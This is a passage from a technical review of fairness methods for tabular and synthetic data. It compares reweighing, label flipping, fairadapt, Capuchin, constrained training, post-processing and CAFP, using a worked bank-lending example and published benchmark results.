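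To make this into a test, an analyst chooses an opportunity set, the changeable characteristics that represent a person's opportunities. A predictor gives someone equal counterfactual opportunity if, for every possible outcome, the values of these characteristics that would explain the outcome have the same distribution for that person as for the population.

Bynum and colleagues simulated a hiring process with age as the protected attribute. When both age groups had the same qualifications, every model passed as long as it did not use age or circumstances related to age. When those circumstances also affected one of the qualifications, no model passed, and even random decisions would have failed. The groups' qualifications already differed before anyone made a decision, so changing the decisions could not make them equal. If the analyst considered that difference acceptable and left the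 qualification out of the opportunity set, a model could easily pass by ignoring it.

They found the same pattern in a sample of 5,000 law students. When the opportunity set included LSAT scores, every predictor failed, including a random one and one designed for counterfactual fairness.

A publisher of synthetic data could not use this criterion as a target for edge removal, because filling in the outcome column at random might not satisfy it. The criterion is more useful for showing that the cause of an inequality lies before the decision, where a lender or employer may have little control. It avoids the dispute about changing race, but it still requires a causal model and its noise terms, so the uncertainty about the graph remains.

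### Who chooses the explanatory variables

Even when people agree on the graph, someone has to decide which variables are explanatory. *Causal Fairness Analysis* says that domain experts, social scientists, economists, policymakers and lawyers should study where biases come from and what society expects, and that engineers should then build methods that meet those expectations. In the experiments, engineers have usually chosen the explanatory variables themselves. Van Breugel and colleagues, for example, chose four for Adult because they considered demographic parity too strict. They also write that fairness requires careful public debate, which researchers have little opportunity to hold when testing a generator.

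The choice matters because an explanatory variable can pass on the effects of past discrimination. Van Breugel and colleagues give the route from education through a person's CV to a job as one example of a fair route. If some applicants went to worse schools because of their race, that route passes the disadvantage on. Department choice at Berkeley may also pass on disadvantage, since *Causal Fairness Analysis* attributes the effect of sex on it to social pressures.

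A variable can also measure a legitimate quality less accurately in one group. Suppose qualification at the bank means holding a certificate, and 60% of each group are capable of managing a loan. All the capable people in group A = 1 have the certificate, but only two thirds of those in group A = 0 do, because fewer of them could afford the course. The qualification rates are then 0.6 for A = 1 and 0.4 for A = 0, the same as in the bank's file.

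The score 0.3 + 0.4R satisfies conditional fairness because people with the same certificate status get the same score. But equally capable people still have unequal chances, since capable applicants average 0.70 in group A = 1 and 0.57 in group A = 0.

Comparing a DECAF table made with the certificate's influence allowed to one made without it would show how much difference the certificate makes, but not whether it is a fair measure. To judge that, the bank would need evidence from outside its file, such as repayment records for people who received loans without a certificate.

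## Comparison with pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing

Publishing a fair synthetic table is a form of pre-processing, because it changes the data before anyone trains a model. The publisher repairs the data once, whereas most other methods depend on whoever builds or runs the model.

### Weights, flipped labels and adjusted columns

**Reweighing** gives each record a weight that makes group and outcome independent. For group a and outcome y, the weight is

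P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

At the bank, approvals in group A = 1 make up 35% of the records, but would make up 25% if group and decision were unrelated. These approvals and the refusals in group A = 0 each get a weight of 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. The other records each get 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. Both groups then have a weighted approval rate of 0.50.

A model trained on the weighted file still has a gap of 0.10 on real applicants, or 0.18 if the lender drops A. The weights also change the share of applicants who are qualified, from 60% to 51% in group A = 1 and from 40% to 49% in group A = 0.

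Zeng, Ward and Cheng (2024), in *FairRR*, tested a version that resamples rows in these proportions. It lowered the gap on Adult from 0.188 to 0.091, and on COMPAS from 0.283 to 0.033. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on Adult and 1.7 on COMPAS.

FairRR flips some recorded outcomes at random. It relies on earlier proofs that, for many group definitions of fairness, the most accurate fair classifier uses a separate cut-off for each group. Flipping labels at different rates in the two groups moves the cut-offs that a model learns. Suppose the bank turns one in six approvals in group A = 1 into refusals, and one in six refusals in group A = 0 into approvals. The chance of approval becomes about 0.25 + 0.33R + 0.17B in both groups, so the flips exactly cancel the officers' direct preference. A lender who approves everyone with a score above 0.5 now accepts 60% of group A = 1 and 40% of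 group A = 0, compared with 60% and 8% under the officers' own scores. To narrow the gap further, the bank would have to flip more labels, and the model would then have to use A to favour group A = 0.

On Adult, FairRR cut the parity gap to 0.007, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.0%. TabFairGAN, the generator with a fairness penalty, left a gap of 0.023, with accuracy of 80.4%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that TabFairGAN does worse because it has to learn every column, while FairRR changes only the outcome. FairRR can also reduce differences in error rates. When set to target equality of opportunity, it lowered the difference between the groups' true positive rates from 0.184 to 0.024, with almost no loss of accuracy.

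Synthetic rows can also supplement the real ones. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) added synthetic rows to the smaller group until its ratio of outcomes matched the larger group's. Across four datasets, this generally gave better equalised odds and parity than TabFairGAN, and a higher AUC. The method needed no causal graph, but the training data still contained all the real records.

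Two older methods change the other columns. **Disparate impact removal** shifts each column until its distribution is similar in both groups. A model trained on shifted columns needs the same shift at decision time, so the bank would have to know each new applicant's A. **Learned fair representations** replace the columns with a new encoding, trained to hide the group but keep information about the outcome.

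### fairadapt and Capuchin

Disparate impact removal ignores the order in which columns influence one another. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) introduced fairadapt, which follows the causal graph. In the paper's example, sex affects education and salary, and a lender predicts repayment. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, the method gives her the level of education that is ahead of 60% of men. It then finds her salary rank among women with her original education and gives her the salary at the same rank among men with her adjusted education. It leaves explanatory variables unchanged.

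Columns of zeros and ones have no exact ranks, so fairadapt adjusts them partly at random. If the bank takes A = 1 as the baseline, fairadapt changes each unqualified applicant from group A = 0 to qualified with probability 1/3, and each unfavoured postcode to a favoured one with probability 3/4. A model trained on the adjusted file gives both groups of real applicants an average score of 0.70, provided the bank adjusts each new applicant's data in the same way. If the bank averages over the random adjustments, the model's AUC for predicting the officers' decisions is about 0.74. Edge removal achieves demographic parity at the bank only with an AUC of 0.50.

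The ranks rely on the untestable assumption that a person would keep the same rank in the other group. If this is false, the claim about individuals fails, but Plečko and Meinshausen prove that predictions still satisfy demographic parity, provided that there are no explanatory variables, nothing in the graph causes A, and the rest of the graph is correct.

They also found a problem with adjusting only the input columns when some variables are explanatory. Suppose the bank accepts qualification as explanatory and adjusts postcodes, but does not adjust the recorded decisions. Those decisions still contain the officers' preference for A = 1, and qualification is now the only column that contains information about A. The model therefore gives qualification too much weight, and the gap is 0.093 instead of 0.08. Adjusting the recorded decisions as well solves this.

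Plečko and Meinshausen also connect their method to equalised odds and calibration, but the connection is weaker than it looks. They obtain equalised odds when the protected attribute affects the outcome, the outcome affects the other columns, and people accept the outcome as fair. Fairadapt then changes nothing, and equalised odds follows from the graph. At the bank, where A also affects qualification and postcode directly, declaring the outcome fair would leave the error rates unequal.

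Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built around justifiable fairness, doesn't need a causal graph. The user lists the explanatory variables, and Capuchin inserts or deletes rows until the outcome is independent of all the other columns among people with the same values of the explanatory variables. Dropping those other columns would also work, but Salimi and colleagues point out that a publisher may have to release every column.

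In a sample of 1,000 of the bank's applicants, 500 are qualified. The officers approved 90% of the qualified applicants with A = 1 and the favoured postcode, but only 50% of those with A = 0 and the unfavoured one. The repair must give all four types of qualified applicant the same approval rate. Deleting refusals until every type reaches 90% requires the fewest changes. Among unqualified applicants, deleting approvals brings every type down to 10%. After about 187 deletions, a model learns the score 0.1 + 0.8R.

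This is the earlier example of a justifiably fair score that gives qualification too much weight. Its gap of 0.16 is twice the gap that edge removal leaves with the same explanatory variable. A repair that kept the average approval rates of qualified and unqualified applicants, 73% and 27%, would leave a gap of 0.09. A publisher should therefore check what a repair does to the explanatory variables, as well as how many rows it changes.

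On Adult, Capuchin's most flexible algorithm removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a shorter account of the system, reports that Capuchin's repairs reduced discrimination about as much as dropping the columns did, with much higher accuracy. It attributes the higher accuracy to the fact that the repairs enforce independence only approximately, so some of the advantage comes from dependence left in the data.

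*CausalPre* (2025) also repairs data for justifiable fairness. Like Capuchin, it assumes that the classifier closely matches the distribution of its training data. DECAF makes much the same assumption about users. But the rows Capuchin keeps describe real people, so a publisher with confidential records could not release the result without further protection.

### Constraints and penalties during training

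In-processing minimises the prediction error subject to a limit τ on unfairness, or adds a penalty:

error + λ × unfairness

At the bank, a model trained to minimise squared error while keeping the groups' mean scores equal learns 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.2A. This is the score from the earlier example in which the routes cancel, so the gap returns if somebody later drops A.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi describe two standard versions. Exponentiated gradient reduction works like a two-player game. One player trains a classifier to lower the error, and the other raises the penalty on any fairness limit the classifier breaks. They repeat this until neither can gain much. Grid search reduction trains a model for each penalty on a list and picks the one with the best trade-off between error and fairness.

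Both measure unfairness on the training data, so a model trained on synthetic data can stay within the unfairness limit on that data and still exceed it when applied to real people.

### Adjusting a finished model's decisions

An institution can add post-processing to any classifier already in use, which is why *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates group-specific thresholds.

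**Equalised odds post-processing** picks decision rules that give both groups the same error rates. Suppose the bank has a perfect model of its officers and approves everyone with a score above 0.5. Among people the officers approved, the model approves 74% of group A = 1 and 19% of group A = 0. Among people they refused, it approves 28% and 3% respectively. The bank can equalise these rates by approving every qualified applicant in both groups, plus a random one in seven of the unqualified applicants from group A = 0 who have the favoured postcode. The rates become 74% and 28% for both groups. Accuracy falls only from 73.2% to 72.9%, and the bank approves 60% of group A = 1 and 42% of group A = 0.

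This works well because the bank has the scores. Some software uses only the yes-or-no decisions and switches a share of them at random. With that software, the bank could reach at most 57% accuracy, because the decisions don't show which refused applicants came close to approval.

**Reject-option classification** changes only uncertain decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group. If the bank treats scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as uncertain, it approves everyone in that band with A = 0 and refuses everyone with A = 1. The gap in approval rates drops from 0.52 to 0.20 with no loss of accuracy, because the people whose decisions change had a score of exactly 0.5. If the band runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap reverses to 0.04 in favour of people with A = 0, and accuracy falls to 68.4%.

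**Calibrated equalised odds** tries to bring error rates together while keeping the scores usable as probabilities.

All three methods require each applicant's A and treat equally scored people from different groups differently. This can lead to complaints of disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity.

### CAFP and the influence of proxies

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, wanted a method that avoids this. CAFP stands for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions. It asks the model for two scores, one with A = 0 and one with A = 1, and reports their average:

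fair score = ½ × (score with A = 0 + score with A = 1)

The method does not use the applicant's real A, so the lender need not know it. In one example, a company rents a credit-scoring model that takes sex or age as an input. The company cannot retrain the model but can query it twice.

For the bank's model, the average is 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B. DECAF's cut for fairness through unawareness produces the same score when the surrogate is drawn from the marginal distribution. Both leave a gap of 0.20, including the 0.12 that comes through postcode, so CAFP does not address redlining.

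Despite its name, CAFP does not use counterfactuals in the causal sense. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that they use the word "counterfactual" only in an operational sense. For the applicant with A = R = B = 0, CAFP averages predictions of 0.10 and 0.30 to get a score of 0.20. The method of Zhou and colleagues also averages two predictions, but it first works out how the applicant's qualification and postcode would have changed, and gives a score of about 0.34.

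CAFP provably achieves demographic parity if the other columns are independent of A and the groups are of equal size, but the independence assumption rules out proxies for A.

Their second guarantee is wrong as stated. It limits the difference in error rates after averaging to at most half the average change in score when A switches. For a model that never receives A, such as the one the bank gets by deleting that column, switching A changes nothing, so the bound is zero. Yet among people whom the officers approved, this model's average score is 0.71 for the group A = 1 and 0.53 for A = 0. The proof treats the difference between two groups of different people as if it were the effect of switching one person's A. Arévalo and Oliva suggest using the bound to certify models for regulators, but doing so would approve any model that discriminates only through proxies.

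Their experiments are more useful. With logistic regression, the results were:

| Dataset | Measure | No correction | CAFP | Equalised odds | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 84.6% | 84.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| | Parity gap | 0.187 | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.046 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.5% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| | Parity gap | 0.236 | 0.163 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| German Credit | Accuracy | 74.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
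| | Parity gap | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.006 |

CAFP barely reduces accuracy, but it leaves the largest gap of the three corrections on every dataset. Its effect also depends on the model. With a random forest on Adult, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Most of the forest's information about sex probably came from columns such as relationship and marital status, which CAFP does not change.

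Reject-option classification overcorrected on the Adult dataset, as the bank's wider band does. It changed the average difference in error rates from 0.096 against one group to 0.105 in that group's favour.

### The benchmark on private synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi asked which stage works best when a model has to be trained on differentially private synthetic data. They used Adult, COMPAS, a newer census dataset for Utah and an artificial dataset with known biases. Like MST, their main synthesizer, AIM, works from noisy counts, but it chooses further counts in rounds. They tried twelve privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, three types of classifier and 20 random seeds, and tested every model on real people's records.

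Reweighing gave the most consistent improvement of the pre-processing methods, mostly in parity, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Disparate impact removal made hardly any difference, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute partly to their uniform preparation of the data. Learned fair representations left the smallest gaps of the three but lost a lot of accuracy, and on COMPAS the new encoding sometimes removed one of the two outcomes.

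In-processing preserved accuracy and corrected less. Exponentiated gradient reduction brought modest gains, and grid search brought almost none.

Post-processing had the most consistent trade-offs. Equalised odds post-processing and reject-option classification strongly reduced disparities at most privacy budgets with a limited loss of accuracy, but the calibrated version of equalised odds was erratic. Angelozzi and Arcolezi explain that post-processing adjusts the model's decisions, while the other methods must learn a correction from noisy rows.

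The comparison between stages used a single score that combined accuracy and fairness, measured as the distance from a perfectly accurate and perfectly fair model. The best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of matched comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79%. The average margins were small, about 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score gives equal weight to accuracy and fairness, so somebody with other priorities could rank the stages differently.

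Fairness methods as a whole lowered the parity gap by 0.088 on average and the difference in true positive rates by 0.119, but they widened the difference in overall accuracy between groups by 0.020.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned post-processing on real records withheld from the synthesizer, an advantage that outside users with only the published table would lack. The privacy guarantee does not cover those records. Repeating the experiment with private calibration data led to the same conclusion, which makes the result more relevant to outside users.

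The choice of synthesizer also affected accuracy. With MST, accuracy stayed well below what the same fairness methods achieved on real data, even with a large privacy budget, and later corrections cannot restore information missing from the synthetic table.

### Generator cuts in the same benchmark

Golob and colleagues added their three cuts to this benchmark, using MST tables and the XGBoost classifier with five random seeds. These are the parity gaps on real people:

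| Stage | Method | Adult, epsilon 1 | Adult, epsilon 10 | COMPAS, epsilon 1 | COMPAS, epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No correction | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| | Disparate impact removal | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.205 |
| | Learned fair representations | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| In-processing | Exponentiated gradient | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
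| | Grid search | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Post-processing | Reject option | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| | Equalised odds | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| | Calibrated equalised odds | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.485 | 0.415 |
| Generator | Fairness through unawareness | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| | Conditional fairness | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

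On Adult at a privacy budget of 10, the cut for demographic parity left a gap of 0.006, compared with 0.015 for equalised odds post-processing. Golob and colleagues call this a tie. On COMPAS, post-processing did clearly better, leaving a gap of 0.023 compared with 0.148 for the cut.

These gaps are little help in choosing a method for a lender, because no method was more than about a point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, which is right 76% of the time on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. On Adult, predicting a low income for everybody would give a smaller gap than any method in the table, and the models may have been doing nearly that. Even with no correction, the gap on Adult was only 0.073, whereas models trained on the real data have gaps near 0.18, so the MST data had already lost much of the disparity, probably along with much of what predicts income. The benchmark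 did not report AUC, which might have helped distinguish a fair model from one that predicts little.

The comparison also scores equalised odds post-processing on parity and omits error rates, even though the method is designed to equalise error rates across groups rather than to achieve parity.

Golob and colleagues argue that whether a correction lasts matters more than how the gaps compare. Users can drop or replace any correction made after release, whereas the effect of a cut inside the generator stays in the released table. This is a strong argument against relying on in-processing or post-processing for public data, but it supports pre-processing as much as the generator, because a publisher can also flip labels or resample rows before release. The generator's advantage over pre-processing is that it can provide confidentiality in the same step.

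### Which method suits which institution

The accuracy figures below come from the experiments and bank examples above and in earlier sections, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Method | Notions it can meet | Causal graph needed? | A needed at decision time? | Who controls it | Survives release to strangers? | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge removal in a generator | Unawareness, conditional fairness, demographic parity, path-based notions | Yes, though count-based generators use a learned graph | No | Publisher | Yes | Small for unawareness, often severe for demographic parity |
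| Reweighing | Demographic parity, approximately | No | No, but the bank's gap is smaller with it | Publisher or model builder | Yes, if the publisher resamples rows | Small to moderate |
| Label flipping (FairRR) | Demographic parity, or equal rates for one type of error | No | Usually | Publisher or model builder | Yes, if users keep A | About 2 points on Adult for parity |
| Capuchin | Justifiable fairness | No, only a list of explanatory variables | No | Publisher or model builder | Yes, but most rows are real | About 1% on Adult for half the discrimination |
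| fairadapt | Demographic parity, counterfactual fairness, versions with explanatory variables | Yes | Yes | Model builder | No, users must adjust new people too | AUC from 0.83 to 0.74 at the bank |
| Constrained training | Any notion that the builder can measure in training | Only for causal notions | Depends on the model | Model builder | No | Small in the benchmark, with modest gains |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Equalised odds | No | Yes | Whoever makes the decisions | No | 2 to 5 points in the CAFP tests |
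| Reject option | Smaller gaps, no exact notion | No | Yes | Whoever makes the decisions | No | 1 to 6 points in the CAFP tests |
| CAFP | Unawareness | No | No, but the model must accept it as an input | Whoever makes the decisions | No | Under 1 point |

The case for edge removal is strongest when a statistical office publishes loan records for unknown users. The office cannot supervise those users, it has to protect confidentiality, and many lenders will refuse to use A. Conditional fairness is suitable here if the office can defend its graph and its explanatory variables. If the office wants demographic parity, it should also test flipped labels or a generator trained with a penalty, because removing edges may leave little useful information in the table.

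A bank that builds its own model from its own records has little reason to use synthetic data for fairness. It can add a fairness constraint to training, measure the result on real applicants and adjust the constraint when the population changes. If it has a trustworthy causal graph and is allowed to use A, fairadapt lets it correct postcodes without discarding them. A bank that rents a model has fewer options. CAFP is easy to add and removes the direct use of A, but the bank would still have to test for proxies.

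Post-processing is the natural choice for fairness criteria that depend on true outcomes, such as equalised odds, which edge removal cannot generally target. A lender with repayment records can measure its error rates in each group and set its thresholds accordingly. If users keep A, a publisher can do something similar by changing the outcome column before release, as in the relabelled bank table.

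A lender sees repayment only for people who got a loan, so equal error rates among past borrowers may hide unequal ones among the applicants it refused. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes a post-processing method by Mishler and colleagues for counterfactual equalised odds, which compares predictions with the outcome that would have followed a particular decision, such as granting the loan. This method requires causal assumptions, because the lender has to estimate whether the people it turned away would have repaid.
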